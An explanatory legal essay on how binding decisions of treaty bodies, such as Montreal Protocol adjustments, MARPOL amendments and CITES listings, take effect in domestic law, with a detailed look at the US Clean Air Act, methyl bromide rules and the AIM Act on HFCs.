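# Domestic legal effect of binding international decisions taken without legislative approval

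## How a state can be bound by a decision its legislature never voted on

States usually change a treaty by negotiating a new text, which each state must then agree to. Many treaties on technical subjects also let a body of member states, often a yearly meeting or a standing committee, change the treaty's limits, dates or lists by a vote. The change then binds states whose legislatures never considered it, and sometimes states that voted against it. Governments have managed ozone protection, shipping safety and drug control this way for decades. Some proposed treaties on artificial intelligence would give an international body similar power over how much computation developers may use to train a model.

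When an international organization makes a binding decision, lawyers ask separately whether the state now owes something to the other members and whether anyone inside the state, such as a court, agency or company, has to act differently. The state can easily have an obligation to the other members that doesn't change what anyone inside it has to do.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

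The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules for treaties. A conference usually adopts a treaty's text by a two-thirds vote, but adoption does not yet bind any state. States then sign. A signature can fully bind a state if the treaty provides for it, but states sign most multilateral treaties "subject to ratification", according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. A state that has signed on those terms must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

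Ratification is the later act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, normally by depositing a formal document with the depositary, which keeps the treaty's records. The treaty enters into force on the date it specifies or when the conditions it sets are met. A state that ratifies after that ordinarily becomes a party on the date it consents.

Ratification, in the international sense, is an act by a government towards other governments. People often use the word for the parliamentary vote that comes before it, which is understandable because the legislature acts between signing and ratification. The gap between the two began as a check on envoys who might exceed their instructions when post was slow. According to IMO, many states now like the gap because it gives them time to pass any necessary laws and meet their constitutional requirements before ratifying. A later vote in a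 treaty body usually comes with no such gap.

American practice is looser than the textbook version. The Constitution has the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but Galbraith (2017), in *From Treaties to International Commitments*, found that the United States far more often uses other routes. Some agreements are approved by a majority of both houses of Congress, before or after negotiation. The president concludes others alone. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect for the United States without any specific approval from Congress. The original commitment may therefore also have been made without a vote in the legislature. Galbraith adds that the president mostly cannot make domestic law alone. To do so, the executive needs Congress to act or an older statute that already delegates enough power.

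### Why treaties contain a shortcut

Every state must go through the same process again to accept an ordinary amendment. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A treaty amended several times can therefore exist in several versions at once, with different obligations between different pairs of states.

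A treaty can also go unchanged because too few parties accept its amendments. Early shipping conventions required acceptance by a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, before an amendment took effect for anyone. As membership grew, that share came to mean more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS) in six years between 1966 and 1973, but according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), none received enough acceptances. In 1974 the states wrote a new convention that included those amendments.

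Kristina Daugirdas, a law professor at Michigan, observes in *Bradley Book Symposium* that states could have drafted one treaty after another. They set up institutions instead, she writes, partly so that obligations would keep pace with technology and science. Her piece is part of a debate on a book about international law in American courts.

A treaty can set its own amendment procedure because the general rules on amendment are defaults, and Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to express consent by any means the parties agree on. A state that ratifies a treaty with a simplified amendment procedure has agreed in advance to the amendments adopted under it, so formally it is not bound against its will. But it agreed without knowing what those amendments would be, and how much its advance consent should reassure a legislature depends on how tightly the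 treaty limits the procedure.

### Ozone: a vote that binds the losers

The limits on such decisions are clearest in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Article 2(9) lets the parties make "adjustments" to the scores that express how much damage each chemical does, and to the amounts and deadlines that restrict how countries produce and consume controlled chemicals.

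The parties base an adjustment on the periodic scientific and economic assessments that the protocol requires. The secretariat circulates the proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, where the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. They may vote only if that fails, and the proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that operate under the protocol's Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. The depositary notifies the parties of the result, and the adjustment enters into force for all of them six months later unless the decision sets another date. The protocol has no procedure for a party to object.

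Under the double majority, developing countries cannot pass a decision alone, even if they cast two-thirds of the votes. Suppose 150 parties vote, 100 of them developing countries. If only those 100 vote yes, the decision fails because it lacks a majority among the other 50. The original text instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users. An amending text published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced that condition with the two majorities.

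The six months run from the depositary's notice rather than the vote. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995. The notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), gave 5 August 1996, almost eight months after the vote, as the date most of them would take effect for every party.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 at which the parties used the power. For example, the protocol as signed in 1987 required developed countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments that no state had to ratify turned this into a cut of three-quarters by 1994 and a ban from 1996, with an exception for uses the parties agree are essential.

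The parties cannot use an adjustment to control a chemical that the protocol does not already cover. Adding one requires an amendment under the procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (a different Vienna convention from the one on treaty law). The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* therefore lists adjustments and amendments separately, even when one meeting adopted both. The parties added hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, through an amendment agreed at Kigali in 2016. A state that stays out of the Kigali Amendment has no hydrofluorocarbon limits to adjust. There is almost no limit on how strict an adjustment can be for a chemical already listed, since a vote can reduce the permitted amount to zero.

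### Shipping: silence counts as consent

After the SOLAS failures, the maritime states shifted the burden to objectors by adopting tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first. SOLAS amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, uses a typical form of the procedure, which IMO describes in its answers to common questions. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must adopt an amendment, and abstentions do not count. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up half of world tonnage. Otherwise the parties are deemed to have accepted it, and six months later it binds every party except those that formally objected.

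A single government can therefore opt out of an amendment, which no party to the Montreal Protocol can do with an adjustment. But the amendment binds the state unless its government objects within the objection period, so a legislature that dislikes the amendment must notice it and get the government to object in time.

Tacit acceptance is uncontroversial for routine technical changes. It became very controversial when the IMO tried to use it for the Net-Zero Framework, a set of MARPOL amendments that would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A committee approved the draft in April 2025 and met in October to adopt it. Some states then proposed explicit acceptance instead, so that the rules would take effect only after enough governments had expressly agreed. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association,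 calls this dispute crucial to understanding what happened. The draft's fixed dates fell just after the 16-month tacit acceptance period. Under explicit acceptance, the start date would have been uncertain, and some duties might have fallen due before the rules were in force. The meeting came close to voting on the procedure, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the delegates adjourned for a year.

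The United States later objected on principle, in writing, to tacit acceptance, which assumes a state's support unless the state speaks up. Its submission, quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission*, argued that the procedure was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". BIMCO had already argued that tacit acceptance has been the IMO's norm for 50 years and gives the industry a date it can plan around. Both points seem partly right. The procedure has the same legal force whatever the stakes, but states are plainly less willing to let it operate when the stakes are high.

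The framework has still not passed. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the IMO had not reconvened the adjourned session and that talks in April would consider a new text, with rules to start in 2029. The outline for that text is weaker than the original, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), and may not win a majority either.

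### Drugs: 53 states vote for everyone

Three UN conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, require states to control drugs and the chemicals used to make them. Each convention lists the substances it covers. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, decides what is on the lists, and a party without a seat on the commission has no vote.

*Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, explains how the rules differ by convention. Under the 1961 convention, a decision needs a simple majority of those voting and takes effect for each party on the day that party receives notice, but the commission can only accept or reject what the World Health Organization recommends. The 1971 and 1988 conventions require two-thirds of all members (36 votes) and allow 180 days before a decision takes effect. Any party may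 ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision, and the council's answer is final.

A decision by simple majority can pass narrowly. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) reported that on 2 December 2020 it voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the 1961 convention's list of especially harmful drugs. The motion would have failed if one state had switched its vote from yes to no.

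Only the 1971 convention lets a party exempt itself from some of the controls on a newly added substance. Under Article 2(7), the party must give notice within the 180 days that "exceptional circumstances" prevent it from applying all the controls, and must explain why (FCDO, 1993). It keeps a reduced set of duties. If a previously uncontrolled substance is placed in the strictest schedule, for instance, the party must still require licences for manufacture, trade and distribution (*Convention on psychotropic substances*, 2024).

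### The Security Council and the International Court of Justice

Two United Nations organs, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice, also issue binding decisions. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which require nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Many Council resolutions are only recommendations and are not binding. The Court decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind only the states in the case.

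| Decision | Who decides | Vote | Opt-out | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Meeting of the parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | None | Six months after the depositary's notice |
| MARPOL amendment by tacit acceptance | Parties, in an IMO committee | Two-thirds of those voting | Yes, by objecting in time | At least 16 months after adoption |
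| Drug listing, 1961 convention | Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Simple majority of those voting | None | On receipt of the notice |
| Drug listing, 1971 convention | Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Two-thirds of members | Partial, for added substances | 180 days after the notice |
| Security Council decision | 15 member states | Nine votes and no veto | None | At once, or on the date it sets |
| International Court of Justice judgment | The judges hearing the case | Majority | None, once the court has jurisdiction | The day the court delivers it |

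### What happens inside the state

The last column concerns obligations between states. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from using its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. A government whose parliament refuses to act is therefore in breach, and other states can complain. A narrow exception covers a state that joined a treaty in manifest breach of its own fundamental rules on who may do so. These obligations do not themselves tell private parties, such as factory managers, what to do. The IMO cannot enforce its conventions itself, and relies on governments to write the rules into national law and punish violations.

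Lawyers classify states by how treaties enter national law. In a monist system, a treaty in force is automatically part of domestic law, and courts can apply it directly if it is precise enough. In a dualist system, a treaty has no effect on private rights and duties until the legislature passes implementing legislation, which turns the obligation into domestic law. Britain is the standard example of a dualist system, and the Netherlands of a monist one. The United States combines the two. Its Constitution makes treaties the law of the land, but courts apply only the provisions they consider self-executing, meaning usable without a further statute.

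The labels "monist" and "dualist" were a better guide when treaties did not change. A monist constitution that gives treaties domestic effect may or may not do the same for a decision a committee makes under a treaty 20 years later, and a dualist parliament may have passed a statute that automatically gives domestic effect to every future decision. It is more useful to ask what a particular decision does in domestic law on the day it binds the state. Suppose the parties to the Montreal Protocol move the phase-out date for a listed chemical from 2030 to 2027, and a company plans to make the chemical in 2028. There are four possibilities.

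1. The decision applies at once. The company's production in 2028 is illegal, because the constitution or a statute makes the treaty body's current list part of domestic law.
2. The decision obliges an agency to act. The company may carry on until the agency issues a new rule, but the agency has no choice about issuing one, and somebody may be able to sue if it delays.
3. The decision permits an agency to act. The agency has the power to ban production from 2027 and may decide against it.
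4. The decision does nothing until the legislature passes a new statute. The company can lawfully produce in 2028, even though the state is in breach.

Daugirdas similarly distinguishes three kinds of statute Congress could write: one that implements a single decision, one that commits the country in advance to all of a body's decisions, and one that authorises the executive to implement them without requiring it to. Passing a statute for each decision would require Congress to legislate regularly, which it finds hard, and every failure would put the United States in breach. Committing in advance avoids that workload but invites the objection that Congress has given its lawmaking power to foreigners. Authorising the executive avoids most of that objection, but Congress may then have little say over what the country does in the treaty body. Congress has had to choose among these options in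 the Clean Air Act, the statute through which Montreal Protocol adjustments enter American law.

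## The Clean Air Act and adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Congress committed the United States in advance to whatever the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide about ozone-depleting chemicals, but it gave an agency the job of applying those decisions to companies. The United States ratified the protocol in April 1988. In November 1990 Congress added Title VI to the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, and made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responsible for carrying it out.

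Title VI has its own timetable, set out in full in the U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2021). Congress sorted the chemicals into two classes. Class I covers the most destructive, such as CFCs and the halons used to fight fires. Class II covers the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as a less destructive stopgap. For class I, Congress capped each company's production each year at a percentage of its past output, and banned production from 2000 (2002 for the solvent methyl chloroform). For class II, it scheduled a freeze in 2015 and a ban from 2030.

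Relying on the Code's phase-out dates alone can lead to legal errors, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol have since agreed to earlier ones. Under the Code's schedule, a company could still have made CFCs in 1996 at 40% of its baseline level. The parties' adjusted schedule banned CFC production from that year, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) dates the end of American CFC consumption to 1996. Courts can make this mistake too. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) cited the Code in giving 2000 as the year when almost all class I chemicals were phased out.

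### The three clauses that bring adjustments in

Section 7671(9) of the Code defines the Montreal Protocol, as used in Title VI, as the treaty "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force". This is dynamic incorporation, a reference to an outside text that includes any later changes to it. When the parties adjust the protocol, the meaning of "Montreal Protocol" in the American statute changes without any action by Congress.

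The definition includes an amendment once it has entered into force (the clause does not add "for the United States", which is loose drafting). It includes an adjustment as soon as the parties adopt it, usually more than six months before it binds any state. On a literal reading, an adjustment therefore alters an American statute before it binds the United States internationally. This is odd but useful, because EPA can start writing its rule right after the vote.

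This definition takes effect only through the clauses that use the defined term, and some of those in Title VI are easy to miss. EPA can authorise small amounts of banned chemicals for medical devices or aircraft safety, but only as far as the protocol allows. The president's power to exempt certain chemicals for national security has the same limit, so in principle the parties could narrow it by a vote. Where the protocol gives a chemical a score for ozone damage, EPA's score must be consistent with it.

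Section 7671e creates the duty to speed up. The head of EPA, whom the statute calls the Administrator, "shall promulgate regulations" with a stricter schedule than the one in Title VI if any of these conditions holds:

- scientific evidence leads the Administrator to determine that a faster phase-out "may be necessary" to protect health and the environment;
- the Administrator determines that substitutes make a faster phase-out "practicable";
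- "the Montreal Protocol is modified to include a schedule" that restricts any substance faster than Title VI does.

The conditions on science and substitutes depend on what the Administrator concludes, while the treaty condition depends only on whether the parties have tightened the schedule. Congress also told the Administrator to consider how much time remained under the existing schedule when judging science and substitutes, but gave no such instruction for a change in the treaty.

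Under section 7671m(b), if a provision of Title VI conflicts with a provision of the protocol, "the more stringent provision shall govern". Because of the definition, "the protocol" here means the protocol as adjusted. Under this clause, an adjustment can therefore set stricter limits than Title VI but cannot relax Title VI's own limits. If the parties postponed an HCFC deadline to 2035, for example, the Code's ban from 2030 would still apply. The same clause forbids reading Title VI so as to weaken the country's obligation "to implement fully" what the protocol requires.

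### What EPA can and cannot decide

EPA must act on a stricter adjustment. "Shall" is mandatory, the treaty condition leaves nothing to the Administrator's judgment, and the conflict clause supports the same reading. The agency agrees, concluding in its 2009 rule on HCFCs that the conflict clause "requires the Agency to establish phaseout schedules at least as stringent" as the protocol's. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), a later rule on the same chemicals, also says that the Clean Air Act requires the agency to phase them out in accordance with the protocol.

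EPA can choose when to issue the rule implementing an adjustment, because section 7671e sets no deadline after the parties vote. Anyone may petition for a stricter schedule. EPA then has 180 days to grant or refuse the petition, and if it grants the petition, it must issue the final rule within a year. The Clean Air Act also lets private citizens sue the Administrator for failing to perform a nondiscretionary duty. If EPA ignored an adjustment, it would therefore face a lawsuit with strong support in the Act's text, though the plaintiffs might wait a long time for the rule.

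EPA can also set stricter limits than the parties if the science or the available substitutes justify them, and it decides which companies must make the cuts.

That last power explains why an adjustment needs a rule. The protocol's limits are national totals. Under the HCFC article, for example, "each Party shall ensure" that its consumption stays below a percentage of a baseline. A chemical manufacturer could not tell from this how much it may produce, because the limit covers all the country's producers and importers together. Congress's 1990 timetable instead made it "unlawful for any person" to exceed a percentage of that person's own past output. A court could fine a company under that timetable without help from EPA, which it could hardly do under a national total.

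The argument is weaker for a total ban. If the parties cut a limit to zero with no exceptions, there is nothing left to divide, and the text of section 7671m(b) would support the argument that the stricter provision binds every company from the day it takes effect. EPA has not treated adjustments this way. In the 2009 rule it called Title VI's own ban on using HCFCs "self-effectuating", meaning that it binds companies without a regulation, but it described itself as "incorporating in its regulations" the schedule that the parties had adjusted. Of the four domestic effects a treaty-body decision can have, a stricter Montreal adjustment therefore has the one in which the agency must act and companies can follow the old rule until it does.

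### The 2007 adjustment on HCFCs

The protocol measures HCFCs in "ODP tonnes", which are tonnes multiplied by ozone-depletion potential (ODP), the ozone damage a substance does relative to CFC-11. The Code assigns an ODP of 0.05 to HCFC-22, which was then common in home air conditioners, so 20 tonnes of it count as one ODP tonne. The American baseline for consumption (production plus imports minus exports) is 15,240 ODP tonnes.

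Before 2007 the protocol required the United States to cut consumption by 65% from that baseline by 2010, which left 5,334 ODP tonnes a year. In September 2007 the parties raised the required cut to 75%, which left 3,810. The difference of 1,524 ODP tonnes a year is equivalent to about 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. The change for production was bigger, because the parties had previously only frozen American production at 15,537 ODP tonnes. The adjustment added the same 75% cut, which lowered the limit to about 3,884. Title VI on its own required no cut in 2010.

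| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2007 | The United States proposes a faster HCFC phase-out, one of six proposals |
| September 2007 | The parties adopt the adjustment |
| 14 November 2007 | The parties receive formal notice |
| 14 May 2008 | The adjustment binds every party |
| 23 December 2008 | EPA publishes a draft rule |
| 15 December 2009 | EPA publishes the final rule |
| 1 January 2010 | The final rule and the 75% cut both take effect |

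The rule came 27 months after the vote and 19 months after the adjustment became binding. EPA spent almost a year on comments and revisions after publishing the draft, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2008), and finished 17 days before the deadline. The delay did not put the United States in breach, because the parties had set a future date for the cut. If the cut had been required as soon as the adjustment became binding, the rule would have been 19 months late.

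EPA turned the national limit into permits called allowances, each covering one kilogram of a particular chemical in a particular year. A producer needs both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram, while an importer needs only a consumption allowance. In 2003 EPA had given each company a baseline for the main HCFCs, using the company's best year between 1994 and 1997 because no single year was fair to all of them. Each year's allowances are a percentage of that baseline, and EPA lowered the percentages to comply with the adjustment.

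EPA also chose which chemicals to cut. The protocol limits HCFCs as a group, and each country can decide how to meet the limit. In 1992 environmental and industry groups jointly asked EPA to remove the most damaging HCFCs first. EPA agreed, and ended production and import of HCFC-141b, except for small quantities allowed by petition, before turning to HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b. The text the parties adopted contained little of this, even though an air-conditioning company probably cared more about what happened to HCFC-22 than about the national total.

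The example is good evidence that the process for bringing adjustments into domestic law works, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if an administration disliked an adjustment, because the United States had proposed this one and the scientific case for it was strong. An assessment for the parties had put the expected recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes at 2049, five years later than the previous estimate, mostly because of higher projected emissions of two CFCs and HCFC-22. EPA found that all the conditions for a stricter schedule held, including those on science and substitutes, so the rule did not rest on the treaty condition alone.

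The default was also unusual, because EPA's earlier regulations allowed companies to make and import HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b only until the end of 2009. Without the new rule they would have had to stop, so the industry had good reason to want EPA to finish on time. Agencies must normally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but EPA said that this requirement did not apply and that the rule would be exempt anyway because it relieved a restriction. If the old allowances had continued indefinitely, companies would have benefited from delay, and the 27-month period might have been much longer.

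EPA has since continued the system. Its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2019) sets HCFC allowances for 2020 to 2029, the last decade before the ban.

### No court has tested an adjustment

No American court appears to have decided whether an adjustment is itself domestic law, or whether a judge could order EPA to follow one. The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to national rules under the Clean Air Act, came closest in its 2006 judgment. It observed in a footnote that the protocol allows adjustments "without formal amendment and ratification" and that Congress had included them in its definition of the protocol. But both sides agreed that the disputed decisions, which concerned exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, were not adjustments, so the court's description of the statute was not a ruling on their legal effect.

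Four years later, in *Arkema v. EPA*, a court struck down part of EPA's 2009 rule on HCFCs, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2013) revised the allowances in response. The case concerned how the agency had shared out the allowances after companies traded them, not the size of the national limit or the parties' power to lower it.

No court has ruled on EPA's duty to implement adjustments, because EPA has issued the rules without being sued for them and a company that objects to a rule can usually challenge something that affects it more directly, such as its share of allowances. The duty therefore rests only on clear statutory words and long practice. A company could still argue that Congress had no power to tie American law to future votes abroad, and the practice cannot settle that constitutional question.

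### Methyl bromide: a schedule frozen in 1998

Congress can withdraw the commitment for a single chemical, as it did for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Methyl bromide has an ozone depletion potential between 0.38 and 0.60, about half that of CFC-11, and Title VI requires EPA to put any substance with a value of 0.2 or more in class I. For chemicals added to the list later, the statute lets EPA delay the ban by at most seven years. EPA listed methyl bromide in 1993, so American production was due to end in 2001.

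The parties moved more slowly, adjusting the protocol in 1997 so that developed countries would stop producing methyl bromide in 2005. American growers therefore faced a ban under their own statute four years before their competitors in other developed countries. On 21 October 1998 Congress responded with section 7671c(h), which forbids EPA to end production before 2005. It also orders EPA to follow a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than," the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

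This is static incorporation, a reference to an outside text as it stood on a fixed date. Congress eventually voted to accept the parties' adjustment setting a 2005 deadline, but it declined to accept future adjustments in advance. If the parties had later moved the deadline to 2003, the United States would have had an international obligation to phase out faster, but its own statute would have prohibited EPA from requiring this unless Congress changed the law.

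An environmental group might have answered that section 7671m(b) still makes the stricter provision govern, because the 1998 clause expressly overrides two parts of its own section but not the general conflict clause. That argument would probably have failed, because courts usually prefer a later, specific provision to an earlier, general one, and "not more stringent than" would mean very little if a new adjustment could displace it. The parties kept the 2005 date, so the question did not arise.

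In the same law, Congress let EPA exempt "critical uses" of methyl bromide to the extent the protocol allows. The parties' later decisions on those uses led to the 2006 judgment.

### HFCs: Congress writes its own numbers

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that the Kigali Amendment brought into the protocol, are powerful greenhouse gases but do not deplete ozone, so Title VI is poorly suited to regulating them. In 2015 EPA used Title VI's section on safe substitutes to prohibit certain uses of HFCs, but the D.C. Circuit struck down part of the rule in 2017. According to *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a tracker kept by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), the court held that the section did not allow EPA to make companies replace substances that do not deplete ozone.

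By then the parties had adopted the Kigali Amendment. Congress enacted the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act on 27 December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022, nearly 21 months later. When the United States accepted the international obligation, EPA already had the power to meet it and had issued its first rule.

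The AIM Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the limits directly. They are percentages of a baseline built mainly on average HFC production and consumption from 2011 to 2013:

| Years | Maximum, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onwards | 15% |

The Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown*, a briefing for members of Congress, noted that these numbers appear to match the Kigali commitments. But Congress set them itself in the AIM Act, which does not require EPA to follow the protocol or to tighten the schedule when the parties do.

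HFCs are now controlled substances under the protocol, and the parties can lower their limits by adjustment. EPA may adopt a faster schedule "only in response to a petition", which it may deny. It has to consider substitutes, costs to consumers and overall economic effects, and it cannot set allowances below what the country consumed in the year before its decision. Suppose the parties lowered the limit for 2030 from 30% to 20% of the baseline, and American consumption in the year before EPA decided was 28%. EPA could lower the domestic limit only to 28%. Congress would have to pass a new statute to lower it to 20%, and without one the United States would be in breach.

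Title VI does not close the gap, because its duty to speed up phase-outs applies to class I and class II chemicals, which are listed for harming the ozone layer. Its conflict clause covers "this subchapter", while the AIM Act is in the next subchapter of the Code and, according to an editorial note there, is not part of the Clean Air Act. Congress applied four sections of the Clean Air Act to HFCs, including those on enforcement, citizen suits and judicial review, but did not include the conflict clause. A lawyer could still cite Title VI's definition of the protocol, which has included the Kigali Amendment since the amendment entered into force, but that definition affects only the meaning of Title VI, which does not limit HFC production.

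| | Most ozone-depleting chemicals | Methyl bromide | HFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule EPA must apply | The statute's or the adjusted protocol's, whichever is stricter | The protocol's, as of 21 October 1998 | The AIM Act's |
| Effect of a stricter adjustment | EPA must issue a stricter rule | EPA may not follow it | EPA may follow it after a petition, within limits |
| Who can bring American law into line | EPA | Congress | EPA up to a point, then Congress |

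### The HFC rules in late 2026

The AIM Act gives EPA two jobs, only one of which is in serious political trouble. The first is to keep total HFC production and consumption within the statute's percentages, which EPA does through allowances like those for HCFCs. Harvard EELP records that EPA issued its first allowance rule in October 2021 and a second in July 2023 to cover the years to 2028. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down the first rule's provisions on transport and tracking but upheld EPA's authority over HFCs in blends. It upheld the allowance programme against another challenge in August 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a refrigerant company's constitutional objection to the Act, according to Kurt's *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*.

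EPA may also restrict HFCs in particular kinds of equipment, and in October 2023 it did so for 40 subsectors of refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and aerosols. The Trump administration proposed looser limits and later deadlines in October 2025 and issued the final version, the Technology Transitions Reconsideration Rule, in May 2026 (Gray, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*). The final rule gave industries five more years (Chemnick 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*).

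Manufacturers and environmental groups sued first. On 21 July 2026, 18 states, Washington DC and New York City also sued, objecting to the extra time for commercial refrigeration equipment (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that the administration had praised, has since sued because it thinks EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 11 November 2026).

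None of this changes the national limit on HFC supply, which is the total that the Kigali commitments concern. A supermarket may be able to install HFC equipment for longer, but the statute still caps the supply of refrigerant available to buy. EPA could loosen the equipment rules because Congress had written "may" there, but Congress wrote that the Administrator "shall ensure" compliance with its table of limits on the total. The limit falls from 60% to 30% of the baseline on 1 January 2029, and EPA has no power to postpone the reduction.

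## Other American statutes that follow an international list

Like the ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act, American statutes on wildlife, ships, drugs, chemical weapons and sanctions follow decisions of international bodies. Under some statutes, an international vote changes what is illegal in the United States without a new American rule. Under others, the vote requires an American official to act, or only allows the official to do so. One list in the chemical weapons statute has not changed since 1998. The effect of an international decision usually depends on a few words in the statute.

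### Wildlife and ships: no new rule needed

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lists animals and plants in three appendices. Appendix I prohibits commercial trade, with rare exceptions such as scientific research, and Appendix II allows controlled trade that does not cause a species to decline, according to the Congressional Research Service. A single country can add a species to Appendix III to get other countries' help in regulating the trade. The parties meet about every three years and can change Appendices I and II by a two-thirds vote. A change binds every party 90 days after the meeting, except a party that enters a reservation within that time.

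Section 9(c) of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits "any trade in any specimens contrary to the provisions of the Convention". Section 3 defines the convention as the treaty signed on 3 March 1973 "and the appendices thereto". Congress did not specify which version of the appendices it meant, so an importer could argue that the act covers only the original lists. The government reads it as covering later changes too, which is the better reading because otherwise Congress would have to pass a statute after every meeting of the treaty's parties. Congress has also legislated as if new listings count. In 1982 it required the secretary of state to send it a written explanation whenever the United States votes against a listing and then enters no reservation.

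No agency has to issue a rule before a new listing takes effect. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which administers CITES in the United States, used to reprint the appendices in its regulations, but the Federal Register (1995) described the reprint as "informational and not regulatory". The convention's secretariat kept the official list, and the reprint could be out of date. Changes that the parties adopted in November 1994 took effect on 16 February 1995, but the Service's *Changes in the List of Species in Appendices to the Convention* (1995) came out on 29 September. An importer who relied on the American list in between could have broken the law. In 2007 the Service stopped reprinting the list and began referring readers to the secretariat's.

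Rosewood shows how quickly this works. At a meeting in Johannesburg that ended on 4 October 2016, the parties put almost all rosewood species in Appendix II. The listing took effect on 2 January 2017, and from that day importing rosewood boards without the right papers broke American law. The parties can also loosen restrictions. In August 2019 they exempted finished musical instruments, and the exemption applied in the United States from 26 November. Under the ozone statute, by contrast, an international vote cannot relax the limits Congress set.

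Court cases have mostly concerned particular shipments. In *United States of America v. 3,210 crusted sides of Caiman crocodilus yacare*, for example, the government sought forfeiture of caiman hides under the Endangered Species Act and CITES. In *Castlewood Products v. Norton* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the detention of Brazilian mahogany because officials had reason to doubt the export permits. No court appears to have decided whether Congress may let votes by the CITES parties define an American offence.

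The *Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships*, which Congress first passed in 1980, works similarly but gives the American government a chance to stop a change. The Act makes it "unlawful to act in violation of the MARPOL Protocol", and a knowing violation is a felony. Its definition of MARPOL includes "any modification or amendments" that "have entered into force for the United States". This is dynamic incorporation, but an amendment to which the United States has formally objected does not enter into force for it, and so never becomes part of the statute. The definition also leaves out MARPOL's annexes on sewage and packaged harmful substances, so changes to those have no effect through this Act.

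The Act requires the Senate's consent for amendments to MARPOL's main articles. For amendments to the annexes the Act covers, the secretary of state may take "appropriate action" after consulting the Coast Guard or EPA. Because MARPOL uses tacit acceptance, the United States accepts an annex amendment if the secretary does not object, and this can create a new federal crime.

The amendment that created a low-sulphur zone around North America shows how this works. The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Order Re All Pending Motions* (2013), its judgment in *Alaska v. Kerry*, records the dates:

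| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2009 | The United States and Canada propose the zone |
| 28 August 2009 | EPA publishes a draft rule to match it |
| 26 March 2010 | The IMO adopts the amendment |
| 30 April 2010 | EPA publishes its final rule |
| 1 August 2011 | The amendment enters into force, since no party objected |
| 1 August 2012 | EPA and the Coast Guard begin enforcing a sulphur limit of 1% |
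| 2015 | The limit falls to 0.1% |

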